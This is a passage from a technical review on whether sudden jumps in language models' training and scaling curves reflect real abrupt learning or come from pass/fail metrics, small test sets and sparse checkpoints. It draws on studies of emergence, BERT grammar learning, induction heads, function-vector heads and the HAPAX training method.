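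Differences between answers have the opposite effect. Take two five-token answers, one with p = 1 at every token and the other with p = 0.5. The average p is 0.75, and raising it to the fifth power gives an exact match of 0.24. The true average is (1 + 0.03)/2, or 0.52. A researcher therefore needs the probabilities for each answer, because they must be multiplied within each answer before averaging across answers.

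Even the product of a single item's token probabilities can underestimate the chance of a correct output. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* that a question can have several valid answers, and that an answer can be tokenized in several ways. For example, GPT-4's tokenizer can produce the string "123" from at least three token sequences. The chance of a correct output is the total probability of all tokenizations of all valid answers.

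### Greedy decoding

Many tests use greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every position, instead of sampling. The power law doesn't apply to a single item under greedy decoding. If the right token has a probability of 0.9 at each of five positions, greedy decoding gives the right answer every time, while sampling gives it 59% of the time.

An item counts as correct once the right token is more probable than any other at every position. Its score therefore jumps from 0 to 1, however gradually the probabilities change during training. *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a 2023 post on the blog Windows on Theory, compares this to an athlete training to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump grows gradually, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply.

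The probability the correct token needs to be the top prediction can also change. If one other token holds the rest of the probability, the correct token needs more than 0.5. If thousands of tokens share the rest thinly, 0.1 may be enough. An item's score can therefore change while the correct token's probability stays the same. Suppose that probability is 0.30 and the strongest competing token falls from 0.35 to 0.25 as probability shifts to other tokens. The loss on the correct token remains at 1.20 nats, but the item's score goes from 0 to 1.

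For this reason, accuracy isn't just a rescaled version of the loss. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) identifies this as one reason multiple-choice scores are harder to forecast than loss, because a forecaster has to predict the probabilities of particular wrong options as well as the right one.

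### The spread of difficulty

A test contains many items, and each can flip from wrong to correct at a different time. If items stay correct once they have flipped, accuracy at any step is the share that have flipped so far. If the curve ends at 100%, its 10–90% width is the time between when a tenth of the items have flipped and when nine tenths have.

Here is an invented case. For each item, the probability of the right token rises evenly from 0 to 1 over 2,000 steps, and a single rival holds the rest, so the item flips at 0.5. The items flip at evenly spaced times within a certain period:

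| Period in which items flip | Width of average probability | Width of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 200 steps | 1,600 steps | 160 steps |
| 10,000 steps | 8,000 steps | 8,000 steps |

When the items are almost equally hard, the transition looks one-tenth as wide under accuracy as under average probability, but the two metrics give the same width when difficulty varies widely. Pass/fail scoring makes each item's score jump from fail to pass in either case. With widely varying difficulty, these jumps are spread out enough that accuracy rises gradually.

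Synthetic tests of in-context learning often consist of near-identical items, such as random sequences to copy. Accuracy on these tests should therefore tend to rise more abruptly than accuracy on a mixed set of general-knowledge questions, even if the model's probabilities change equally fast on both.

Mixing items can also produce a jump that no group of items shows on its own. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao describes a test in which results on easy items get worse while results on hard ones improve. Suppose half the items are easy and half are hard. Accuracy falls from 80% to 60% on the easy half and rises from 0% to 20% on the hard half, so overall accuracy stays at 40%. If accuracy on the easy half then holds steady while the hard half keeps improving at the same rate, overall accuracy suddenly starts to rise.

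Hu and colleagues had to deal with the variation in difficulty between questions when they tried to forecast scores for larger models. Small models already answered the easy questions correctly nearly every time and the hard ones almost never, so a single curve for the whole test could fit badly. They suggest fitting a curve to each question and averaging the curves.

### Small test sets

Exact match is often low for much of a training run, and measuring low scores accurately takes a large test. If per-token accuracy is p = 0.5, the true exact-match accuracy on five-token answers is about 3%, and a test of 100 items has no correct answers about 5% of the time. For ten-token answers at the same p, the true accuracy is about 0.1% and the same size of test has no correct answers about 91% of the time, so a model that gets half its tokens right usually scores the same as one that gets none right.

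The number of items a test needs for a 95% chance of at least one correct answer is roughly 3 divided by the true accuracy, or about 100 items at 3% accuracy and 3,000 at 0.1%. As Schaeffer and colleagues point out, scoring individual tokens gives finer resolution, because 100 five-token answers contain 500 tokens.

Small test sets can also create jumps. With 100 independent items and a true accuracy of 50%, the score has a standard error of five percentage points. A rise of ten points between two checkpoints could be partly due to chance, although testing both checkpoints on the same items usually reduces the noise in the difference.

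It is possible to get finer resolution without changing the metric or writing new questions. In Hu and colleagues' method, PassUntil, the model keeps sampling answers to a question until r of them are correct. If this takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is

PassUntil score = r/K

They allowed up to about 100,000 attempts per question and usually set r to 1 or 2. Small models that would score zero on an ordinary test had success rates of around 0.00001, and these rates rose steadily with model size.

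With so few successes, the estimate is noisy and too high on average. For r = 1 and a true rate of 1%, the average estimate is about 4.7%. The bias is proportionally larger for rarer successes, so it flattens the bottom of the curve somewhat. The method also doesn't suit multiple-choice questions, where guessing among four options succeeds 25% of the time and hides small improvements.

### Continuous alternatives

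The simplest continuous replacement for accuracy on multiple-choice questions is the probability of the correct choice. Researchers can use the raw probability or divide it by the total for all the options. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), a study of how models learn grammar, does the latter for pairs of sentences:

score = p / (p + p̄)

Here p belongs to the grammatical sentence and p̄ to the ungrammatical one.

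The two versions can behave differently over training. If a model gives the four answer letters probabilities of 0.02, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.005, the first letter has a raw probability of 0.02 but half of the four letters' total. Learning to answer with a letter could raise that raw probability 20-fold, to 0.4, and leave the share at one half.

Learning the format can also make accuracy jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin et al., 2025) continued training 80 copies of a small language model on news text and four-option exam questions, after resetting each copy's last layer to different random values. When a tenth of the data was exam questions, some copies stayed near 0% accuracy because they didn't produce valid answers. Others reached at least 25%, which is what a model gets by guessing in the right format.

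The Brier score, where lower is better, also takes the other options into account. If q_j is the probability the model gives option j, and y_j is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest, then

Brier score = average over items of Σ (y_j − q_j)²

These three cases give the correct option, listed first, the same probability:

| Probabilities of the four options | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
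| 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.48 | 1 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.72 | 0 |

The probability of the correct choice is the same for all three, accuracy differs only for the last, and the Brier score is different for each.

For answers of several tokens, Zhao and colleagues use the largest loss on any token of the answer, averaged over items:

error = average over items of max(loss₁, loss₂, …, loss_L)

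Each token's loss is conditioned on the correct preceding tokens. In the earlier example, where four tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.3, the average loss is 0.25 nats and the largest is 1.20. The average makes the answer look nearly learned, but the largest loss shows which token is most likely to make the answer wrong.

The largest loss on any token of the correct answer is a close continuous counterpart to exact match. If it is below ln 2, or 0.69 nats, every correct token has a probability above 0.5, so greedy decoding gets the whole answer right. Greedy decoding can also be right when the largest loss is higher, because a token can be the most probable with a probability below 0.5. The largest loss has no cut-off, so it changes smoothly, except that its slope can change suddenly when a different token becomes the one with the largest loss.

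### When the whole answer has to be right

None of these alternatives measures how often the model's answers will be usable. If 100 five-token answers contain 100 wrong tokens, the per-token error rate is 20%. Exact match is 0% if each answer has one wrong token, but 80% if all the errors fall in 20 answers.

Hu and colleagues object to smooth metrics because a smooth curve for another quantity doesn't explain why the score people care about rises when it does. Schaeffer and colleagues know of no study that measures whether human judgment has a threshold.

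In long reasoning, one bad step can ruin everything after it. *Emergent abilities and grokking* adds that nobody may know how to divide a hard problem into simpler steps until someone has solved it, so there may be no per-step score to plot. Even an accurate forecast of the model's loss might then be little help in predicting which problems it will be able to solve.

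## Does the metric create the jump?

Accuracy and exact match can make steady improvement look like a jump, but that doesn't show that they caused any particular jump. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that these metrics caused many of the jumps reported between small and large models. One premise of their argument is much less secure when the curve shows performance over training time rather than across model sizes.

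### The argument about model size

Wei and colleagues collected dozens of cases in which small models scored no better than chance on a task and larger models scored far better. On a BIG-Bench test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with questions from 57 subjects, models from three families with around 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did substantially better.

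Wei and colleagues already suspected that metrics were partly responsible for the jumps. They noted that exact match on a long answer can make many small gains look like a sudden ability. For six BIG-Bench tasks, they computed the loss on the correct answers, and it improved even among small models whose scores were flat. But they considered the lack of partial credit an incomplete explanation at best, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice.

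Schaeffer and colleagues developed this suspicion into an argument with four premises:

- As models get larger, the probability they give to each correct token rises smoothly and predictably.
- The metric converts these probabilities into scores by a nonlinear or all-or-nothing rule.
- The test has too few questions to register the rare successes of small models.
- Researchers have tested too few large models to see the shape of the rise.

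They concluded that the measurement creates the jump, mainly through the metric and secondarily through the small size of the test. The argument also covers classification, because multiple-choice questions are scored all or nothing even though the answer has only one part.

Only the premise about smooth improvement concerns the models themselves. Schaeffer and colleagues justify it with scaling laws, in which a model's average loss falls as a smooth power of its size. But that average covers all kinds of text, and the loss on one task may not follow it, so the premise has to be checked separately for each task.

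### Arithmetic in GPT-3

Schaeffer and colleagues ran that check on arithmetic. They gave four GPT-3 models, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, two solved examples and then a new problem, which was either multiplying two two-digit numbers or adding two four-digit numbers.

Accuracy jumped with model size when the answer had four or five digits. Token edit distance, the number of tokens that someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, improved smoothly on the same outputs. The difference can therefore only have come from the scoring.

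They also wrote more test questions. On the larger test, every model scored above chance, including the smallest, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as expected if a model has to get every digit right. The small models could do a little arithmetic, but the original test had too few questions to detect it.

Most of the rise in correct sums still comes at the largest size, so Berti and colleagues reply that there is no "evaporation of claimed emergent abilities" in these results.

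### The BIG-Bench survey

Schaeffer and colleagues couldn't query most of the other models with reported jumps, so they analysed published BIG-Bench results. They reasoned that if jumps come from models and tasks, a jump should appear under every reasonable metric. At most five of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence, as measured by the emergence score. In a separate set of results that another researcher had labelled by hand, emergence appeared under only four metrics, and two of them, exact match and the multiple-choice score, accounted for over 92% of the cases.

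The 92% figure depends partly on how often BIG-Bench uses those two metrics. If it uses them for most tasks, most of the jumps will appear under them whatever the cause. The stronger evidence is that BIG-Bench often scores the same task with several metrics, and the jumps are mostly missing under the others.

Zhao and colleagues cite the remaining 8% as abilities that stay emergent. But that percentage is based only on which metric each task used, so it doesn't show that any of these abilities jumps on a continuous metric.

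Some curves will also look like jumps by chance, because there are so many combinations of task, metric and model family. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate about a million combinations, although their figures (at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 families) multiply to roughly 90,000. Either number is large enough for this to happen.

For LaMDA, whose outputs were available, they took tasks on which the multiple-choice score jumped and rescored them with the Brier score. The jumps disappeared. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* disputes this evidence on the grounds that a Brier score can improve while a model is still doing worse than guessing. The four tasks have two, two, four and five options per question. The paper infers from the published values that Schaeffer and colleagues divided each Brier score by the number of options, C.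 A model that gives every option the same probability would then score

(C − 1)/C²

which is 0.25 for two options, 0.19 for four and 0.16 for five. Only the largest LaMDA model beat these baselines. If the inference about the division is right, the smooth curves mainly show small models becoming less confidently wrong, and the ability to pick the right answer still appears only at the largest size.

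### Jumps made to order

Schaeffer and colleagues also produced jumps deliberately, in image models for which nobody had reported any. They trained small networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct photographs. The reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead measured the share of images with an error below a chosen cut-off, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly.

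In another experiment, transformers classified handwritten characters in sequences of images and labels, a design adapted from research on in-context learning. Accuracy on single images rose gradually with model size, but the score jumped when every image in a sequence had to be classified correctly.

These experiments show that a metric can create a jump by itself, but they can't show that it created the jumps in language models. The paper does not claim that large language models cannot display emergent abilities, and it allows that some may be genuinely abrupt while others come from the metric. Schaeffer was less guarded in *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI: "The mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The dispute is still open. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026)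 defines emergent abilities by their sudden appearance, then describes the suddenness as contested.

### Replacing model size with training time

A training curve has the same vertical axis as these graphs, but each point is a checkpoint of one model instead of a different model. The premises fare differently under this change:

| Premise | Across model sizes | During training |
|---|---|---|
| Per-token performance improves smoothly | Scaling laws support it for the average loss | Unsafe to assume, because the loss itself can drop suddenly |
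| The metric is nonlinear or all-or-nothing | True of accuracy and exact match | Equally true |
| The test is too small | Often true, and more questions solve it | Often true, and more questions solve it |
| There are too few points | Filling a gap means training another model | Researchers can save checkpoints more often |

Dense checkpoints and a single model are both large advantages. Each point on a model-size curve comes from a separate training run with its own random starting weights. Researchers often use the same random seed (the number that determines a run's random choices) for every size, but Zhao and colleagues point out that the resulting starting weights aren't meaningfully related across sizes. A jump between two sizes may therefore come partly from one lucky run. Neighbouring checkpoints of a single model share nearly all of their training, so a jump between them can't have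 this cause.

The argument that sudden jumps are measurement artifacts assumes that the underlying performance improves smoothly, which is not always true. Small models trained on Markov chains, for example, went through two rapid drops in loss separated by a plateau, even though no pass/fail metric was used. The argument can still be right about a particular training curve, but researchers have to show that the underlying performance improved smoothly in that run.

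The obvious test is to score the same checkpoints with both a pass/fail metric and a continuous one. The pass/fail cut-off is enough to explain the jump if only that metric jumps, but not if both do. However, a continuous metric can mislead in either direction. It may be so nonlinear that it makes a gradual change look abrupt, or it may improve for reasons unrelated to the task, as the Brier score can.

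### Grammar in BERT

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* reports one of the most direct tests on training time. The researchers trained three copies of BERT, a transformer that learns by filling in hidden words using the text on both sides. Each copy had a different seed, and the analysis covered the first 300,000 steps. In all three, the loss dropped steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000.

Two accuracies changed during the drop. The first measured whether attention heads link grammatically connected words, such as an adjective and its noun. For each type of connection, the researchers took the best head and counted how often its strongest link from a word led to the right partner. This accuracy rose quickly, then levelled off while the loss was still falling. The second measured how often the model assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in 67,000 pairs of sentences, one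 grammatical and one not, such as "These patients do respect themselves" and the same sentence ending in "himself". This accuracy began to rise only after the heads had formed.

Both scores have a cut-off, so the researchers replaced them with continuous versions. For the heads, they measured how much attention went to the right word instead of whether that word got the most. For the sentence pairs, they used the grammatical sentence's share of the pair's total probability. Both transitions remained clear with the continuous scores.

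The second replacement removes the cut-off but not the nonlinearity. If d is the difference between the two log-probabilities, the grammatical sentence's share is

share = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

If d rises at a constant rate from −5 to 5 nats, the share goes from 10% to 90% of its total change in 43% of that time, compared with 80% for d itself. Attention weights pass through softmax, which has a similar effect. So although the continuous scores rule out a jump created entirely by a cut-off, some of the remaining steepness could still come from their scale. Plotting d would have been a stricter test. The drop in the loss is better evidence that learning itself sped up, because the loss is logarithmic and doesn't flatten out the way the share does.

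The researchers also tested the horizontal axis. Perhaps the weights simply moved further per step during the drop, which would squeeze ordinary learning into fewer steps. The learning rate offered no obvious reason for this, since its initial increase had ended at step 10,000 and it was falling slowly by then. Even so, they replotted the curves against three measures of how far training had progressed:

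- the overall size of the weights
- the distance between the current weights and the starting weights
- the length of the path that the weights had travelled

The transitions appeared on all three axes. The path length is approximate because it is the sum of straight-line distances between saved checkpoints, which leaves out any detours between them.

A further experiment kept the metric but changed the training by adding a penalty for attention between grammatically connected words, which stopped the specialised heads from forming. The loss then turned downwards much earlier, at around step 6,000, and declined far more gradually. The models never acquired the more complex grammatical abilities. Both curves plot loss on hidden words, so the metric can't explain why only one is steep.

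The researchers acknowledge that transitions like this drop might come from poor training settings and might disappear with a better architecture or optimiser. Even then, the suddenness would come from how these models learned, not from the metric.

The result applies to in-context learning only by analogy. In BERT, as with induction heads, specialised attention heads formed quickly and the related behaviour followed. But BERT reads text in both directions, and the sentence test contains no earlier examples or repeated text for the model to use. The study shows that thresholding doesn't explain every abrupt change during training, but not whether it explains those in few-shot accuracy.

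### Exam questions and the training loss

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* comes closer to few-shot learning because most of its tests include worked examples in the prompt. The researchers trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and tested each one on 12 sets of questions.

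Scores on eight of the twelve test sets improved from the start of training. On the other four, all three models stayed at chance until their training loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. These four were MMLU, the Chinese exam C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of mathematical word problems. Plotted against loss, the scores of all three models fell on the same curve, so a model's size affected its scores only through the loss it had reached.

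The researchers then rescored the MMLU and C-Eval checkpoints by the probability of the correct choice and by the Brier score. The probability of the correct choice showed the same turning point as accuracy. The Brier score improved towards the guessing level of 0.75 before the turning point, but fell below it only afterwards.

The size of the test doesn't explain the flat stretch either. MMLU has 14,042 test questions, so at 25% accuracy the standard error is less than 0.4 percentage points. An increase in accuracy of even two points would have been noticeable.

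The paper applies the same reasoning to an earlier study, in which the loss on correct options fell smoothly during training. The loss on incorrect options also fell, and the two losses separated only near the end. A model can assign higher probability to all the options without getting better at distinguishing the correct ones, so a smooth curve for the correct options is weak evidence against a late turning point.

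Learning the multiple-choice format can also make accuracy jump, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation here. RACE, a reading-comprehension set with a similar format, improved from the start. The word problems have no answer options, yet they started improving at about the same loss as the exams. The researchers think the exams and word problems are simply harder.

However, performance climbed gradually after the loss fell below 2.2, so the turning point was not a jump. In the terms Schaeffer and colleagues use for emergence, the curve is unpredictable, because nothing in its flat part indicates the coming rise, but it isn't sharp. The measurement-artifact argument doesn't explain why the rise begins where it does, and there is no sudden rise here for it to explain.

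The horizontal axis also shows loss, not time, and a rise that is steady against the loss is uneven against tokens. To illustrate with invented values, let the loss after D billion tokens be

loss = 1.5 + 0.7 × (300/D)^0.3

This loss reaches 2.2 at 300 billion tokens, 2.0 at about 920 billion and 1.8 at about 5,050 billion. If accuracy rose 10 percentage points for each 0.2 drop in loss, the first 10 points would take 620 billion tokens and the next 10 would take over 4,100 billion. The accuracy curve would still bend upwards at 300 billion tokens, but it would then flatten over a very long period. The 2.2 figure applies only to this mixture of text and this way of splitting it into tokens, so it can't serve as a general threshold.

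The checkpoints are also too far apart to show how induction heads form. Olsson and colleagues placed the phase change at 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, well before this study's first checkpoint at 43 billion. A formula that Aoyama and colleagues fitted to other models predicts that, with the batch sizes and context length used here, induction heads emerge after about 1 billion tokens in the smallest model and 3 billion in the largest. The models could probably copy from context long before they could use worked examples to answer exam questions. In a separate set of smaller models, scores on the four late sets were still close to chance after as many as 500 billion tokens.

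### Clusters of training runs

Zhao and colleagues studied this question by repeating the same training with many different seeds. For one task, they trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some models solved many of the 40-digit problems and others solved almost none, with few in between.

This split can make a curve jump when a researcher trains only one model per size, because one model may fall in the low group and the next larger one in the high group. On one task, some seeds produced a jump while others produced a steady rise. The share of successful runs mostly grew gradually with size, but the high group itself appeared abruptly, since no two-layer model succeeded and some three-layer models did.

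Exact match on a long sum might create such groups, so Zhao and colleagues rescored the models by the largest loss on any token of the answer. The results still formed two groups. They also used loss to rescore the 80 copies of a language model that they had retrained on news and exam questions. When exam questions made up a tenth of the data, the distribution of loss on the correct answers also had more than one peak. A statistical test found a less than 1 in 1,000 chance of seeing so clear a split if the distribution had a single peak. In some settings, low-scoring models formed groups when measured by loss but not when measured by accuracy. The models' loss on their general training text didn't split into groups.

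The choice of metric still affects how visible the groups are. On a second task, counting up from one number to another, the low group was more spread out under the largest loss than under accuracy. But the groups stayed separate under a continuous metric, when they should have merged if the cut-off had created them.

These graphs compare finished models, with size or data mixture on the horizontal axis. The addition problems came with solved examples in the context, but they tested whether models could handle longer numbers, and Zhao and colleagues did not track induction heads. Comparing the groups also can't show how quickly a successful run improved. The run must have crossed the gap between the groups at some point in training, but that could have taken a few hundred steps or most of the run. An unsuccessful run may have learned a different method, so it can't be used to infer the earlier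 stages of a successful one.

The results do affect how researchers should plot training curves. Suppose 100 runs each improve within 500 steps, but their starting points are spread evenly over 20,000 steps. The average curve would take about 16,000 steps to make the middle 80% of its rise, so it would not show that every run improved quickly. The BERT researchers avoided this problem by plotting their three runs separately.

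## The same training run measured in several ways

Two metrics can show different degrees of abruptness in the same training run either because they measure one quantity on different scales or because they measure different quantities. The measurement-artifact argument covers only the first case. In the second, one quantity can develop suddenly and the other gradually, so both curves can be right.

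A simple model helps to tell the explanations apart. Suppose metrics A and B both depend on a single quantity q, and neither falls when q rises:

A = f(q)  and  B = g(q)

Apart from noise, A and B can then never move in opposite directions. One can stay flat while the other rises, but only in a range where the flat one barely responds, such as accuracy near 0% or attention near 1. The link should also hold when researchers intervene on the model, so if disabling some heads lowers A a lot, B should fall by a matching amount.

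Another test keeps the metric's formula and changes only the tokens it averages over. If the loss jumps on some tokens and not on others, the scale can't be the reason for the difference, because both sets are measured on the same scale.

### Two kinds of attention head in Pythia

Yin and Steinhardt tracked induction heads in the seven Pythia models, along with function-vector heads, which represent the task in a prompt. In most of the models, adding the function-vector heads' combined output to a prompt with scrambled examples restored most of the accuracy lost to the scrambling.

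To score a head, Yin and Steinhardt averaged its output over prompts with correct examples of a task, such as countries followed by their capitals. They then shuffled the answers, so that "Beijing" might follow "Greece", and replaced the head's output with that average. The function-vector score is the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer, averaged over many tasks. Their induction score is a version of the prefix-matching score.

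| Metric | Shape of its curve | Timing in a run of 143,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Induction score, mean of top 2% of heads | Sharp rise, then flat or slightly falling | Around step 1,000 |
| Few-shot accuracy, ten examples | Gradual rise to the end | Starts at about the same time as the induction score |
| Function-vector score, mean of top 2% of heads | Gradual rise to the end | Starts around step 16,000 |

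The induction score and the function-vector score measure different quantities, since they can move in opposite directions in the same head. Many heads that end up as function-vector heads have high induction scores early in training, and these scores fall as their function-vector scores rise. Yin and Steinhardt found no function-vector heads that turned into induction heads.

Few-shot accuracy and the induction score also diverge when researchers disable heads. Few heads rank in the top 2% on both the induction and function-vector scores, but a typical function-vector head has a higher induction score than 90–95% of all heads. To separate the effects of the two kinds, Yin and Steinhardt disabled the strongest induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and vice versa.

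In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling the induction heads then lowered few-shot accuracy about as little as disabling random heads did, while disabling the function-vector heads lowered it substantially. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head mattered about equally for accuracy. The in-context learning score instead depended more on the induction heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as the models grew.

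Yin and Steinhardt disabled heads only in fully trained models, so these results can't show which heads mattered at step 1,000. Accuracy was already rising well before the function-vector heads appeared, so something else must have caused the early gains. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads did, and that function-vector heads account for the later improvement.

The estimate of step 16,000 may also be too late. A head's function-vector score can rise only if the model can produce the right answer. A model that hasn't yet learned any capitals gains nothing from a representation of the capital-city task, so a head could begin to encode the task before its score rises.

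The Pythia curves measure different quantities, and their different measurement scales probably contribute to the disagreement too. The induction curve flattens because attention saturates, while accuracy rises more gradually because it is averaged over tasks of varying difficulty. Yin and Steinhardt did not report a continuous version of few-shot accuracy, so the size of the scale effect is unknown.

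The shapes are much less certain than the difference in quantities. Eight checkpoints have seven gaps between them, so if they span the run, at least one gap is longer than 20,000 steps. Few-shot accuracy could have jumped several times inside such a gap and still look gradual. The timing is imprecise for the same reason, so changes that happened at "about the same time" could be a few thousand steps apart.

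### Training without the incentive to copy

Yin and Steinhardt proposed removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads would still develop. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* describes a related experiment that removes most of the incentive to form induction heads, rather than the heads themselves. The researchers call their method HAPAX, after the linguistic term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

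HAPAX omits a token from the training loss if the same token has already followed the same predecessor earlier in the passage. For example, if "The Dursleys" is split into four tokens, the loss excludes the last three when the phrase recurs. The model still reads the omitted tokens as context, but training no longer rewards it for predicting them.

The researchers trained two one-billion-parameter models using the Pythia settings, one normally and one with HAPAX. Both runs lasted 19,900 steps and covered 41.7 billion tokens, of which HAPAX skipped 31.7%. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, they could follow the curves far more closely than Yin and Steinhardt.

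To check whether leaving out so many tokens was harmful in itself, a third model was trained with the same number of randomly chosen tokens left out of its loss for the first 5,000 steps. By then it continued a repeated random sequence correctly 93.5% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the normal model and 13.3% for the HAPAX model. The HAPAX model therefore copied poorly because of which tokens its loss left out.

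The next table compares the two main training methods. The step numbers for the in-context learning score and for accuracy come from two more pairs of runs.

| Metric | Normal training | HAPAX |
|---|---|---|
| In-context learning score, all tokens | Sudden rise to a peak at step 1,600, then nearly flat | Near zero until step 1,800, then falls below zero |
| In-context learning score, non-copyable tokens | No sudden rise | No sudden rise |
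| Prefix matching | 12 of 128 heads pass 0.8; scores spike early, then decline | 1 of 128 heads passes 0.8; gradual rise over 1,800 steps |
| Few-shot accuracy on abstractive tasks, target label excluded | Below 3% until step 3,000, then rises | Below 3% until step 3,000, then rises |

The most informative comparison is between the first two rows of the normal run, which use the same checkpoints and the same formula in nats and differ only in the text positions included. The second row includes only passages in which neither the 50th nor the 500th token could be copied, and it shows no sudden rise. The jump in the usual score therefore comes from copyable tokens, and a difference of scale can't explain why the second row lacks it.

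The jump closely matches earlier results. In the additional normal runs, the score peaked at 0.45 nats and settled at 0.42, close to the 0.4 nats that Olsson and colleagues reported. The peak came at step 1,600, or about 3.4 billion tokens at 2.1 million tokens per step, which is within their window of 2.5 to 5 billion.

Under HAPAX, the score falls below zero because the model uses context to rule out repetition rather than ignoring it. Every token that counts towards the loss forms a new pair with the token before it, so training encourages the model to predict that pairs won't recur. The model's accuracy at continuing repeated natural text declined during training, and six of its ten strongest prefix-matching heads suppressed the token they attended to. This raises the loss most late in a passage, where more of the text repeats, so the loss at the 500th token rises relative to the 50th.

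The average loss was misleading in a similar way. At step 5,000, the HAPAX model's loss on ordinary text was 3.76 nats, compared with 2.67 for the normal model. Much of the gap comes from text that a model can copy, so the higher average does not mean that the HAPAX model was worse at almost everything.

The researchers also tried to prevent copying by adding the prefix-matching score, computed on the training text, to the loss as a penalty. The score fell, but the models still learned to copy random sequences because their heads had learned to attend one place away from the position used to compute the score. A model with a low prefix-matching score may therefore still be able to copy, particularly if it was trained to lower that score.

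### Abstractive tasks under HAPAX

The researchers used 34 abstractive tasks, in which the model has to answer from its own knowledge, such as giving the capital of Egypt after seeing the capitals of Greece and China. The HAPAX model did worse on nearly all of the extractive tasks, in which the answer appears in the question.

Some abstractive tasks have only a few possible labels, so the right label often appears among the five worked examples and a model can score points by repeating it. The researchers therefore ran a second test in which no example had the same label as the question.

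| Tasks | Examples | Normal training | HAPAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 34 | Any label | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| All 34 | Target label excluded | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| Sentiment | Any label | 64.6% | 17.4% |
| Sentiment | Target label excluded | 2.7% | 36.8% |
| Translation (8 tasks) | Either version | 4.3% | 6.1% |

The overall figures show that abstractive ability survived with much less copying. They are weaker evidence that HAPAX improved it, because excluding the target label favours a model that avoids repetition. On the sentiment task, the normal model's accuracy fell sharply when the right label was missing from the examples, which suggests it mostly repeats labels it has seen. The HAPAX model's accuracy doubled, probably in part because the missing label was now always the right one. Translation is a fairer comparison because the examples rarely contain the answer, and the HAPAX model was only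 slightly ahead on it.

Abstractive accuracy and the in-context learning score differ in timing as well as shape. In the additional normal runs, the score had peaked by step 1,600, whereas accuracy with the target excluded stayed below 3% until step 3,000. Accuracy then climbed while the score stayed on its plateau. The score is measured in nats and has no ceiling at 0.42, so saturation doesn't obviously explain the plateau. The two metrics must depend on at least partly different quantities.

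Scale may still account for some of the delay, because accuracy is a pass/fail metric and the researchers did not plot the loss on the correct answers. Progress could have begun before step 3,000, while accuracy was still flat, so this disagreement may involve both explanations. But accuracy on repeated random tokens is also pass/fail, and it rose first, just as the normal model's loss dropped sharply. Pass/fail scoring alone therefore can't explain why copying came so much earlier than the abstractive tasks.

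These timings also qualify the Pythia result, in which few-shot accuracy seemed to start rising when the induction heads formed. The models have the same basic design, but Yin and Steinhardt's tests included tasks whose answers were in the prompt, and early gains from copying those answers could have made accuracy seem to rise as the heads formed. Their checkpoints may also have been too far apart to separate step 1,000 from step 3,000.

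HAPAX shows that abstractive learning doesn't need the sudden transition, but it doesn't rule out a role for induction heads. At the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy at copying random sequences was still 34% of the normal model's. Function-vector heads also developed under HAPAX and remained important for abstractive tasks. If they need induction heads to develop, a few weak ones may be enough.

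A stricter version of HAPAX also skipped tokens that closely resembled a copyable one, which removed 52.5% of tokens from the loss. Copying accuracy fell by 89% relative to the normal model. Abstractive accuracy was 10.9%, or 12.8% with the target label excluded, and both figures were lower than under normal training. Removing so much other training signal could explain this drop just as well as the reduced copying could.

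The main results come from a single random seed for each method. Two additional seeds gave similar curves, with 8 or 9 heads scoring above 0.8 on prefix matching under normal training and 1 or 2 under HAPAX. Those runs used different hardware and numerical precision, so they are not exact repeats. Two larger models, with 2.8 billion parameters each, scored 23.0% under normal training and 25.2% under HAPAX on the ordinary version of the abstractive tests.

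### Smooth accuracy and changing circuits

In the HAPAX experiment, a metric based on copying jumped before accuracy on other tasks rose. *Beyond Induction Heads* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) found that, on a single task, accuracy changed smoothly while the model's attention patterns shifted.

The transformers had two attention layers. Each input contained four labelled examples, followed by a fifth item to label. In each of three possible tasks, every class of item had a different randomly assigned label, and the fifth item's class did not appear among the examples. The model therefore had to work out from the examples which task applied, then recall the fifth item's label in that task.

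With a single head per layer, the model went through three stages:

| Stage | What the model uses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only the item to be labelled | 30–40% |
| 2 | That item and the labels in the examples | About 75% |
| 3 | The item and the complete examples | 100% |

Accuracy jumped at the start of each stage, and the loss dropped with it. Minegishi and colleagues also tracked three attention measures: how much the final item attends to itself, how much it attends to the example labels, and how much each label attends to the item before it. Because these measures and the continuous loss all shifted at the same points as accuracy, pass/fail scoring did not create the jumps.

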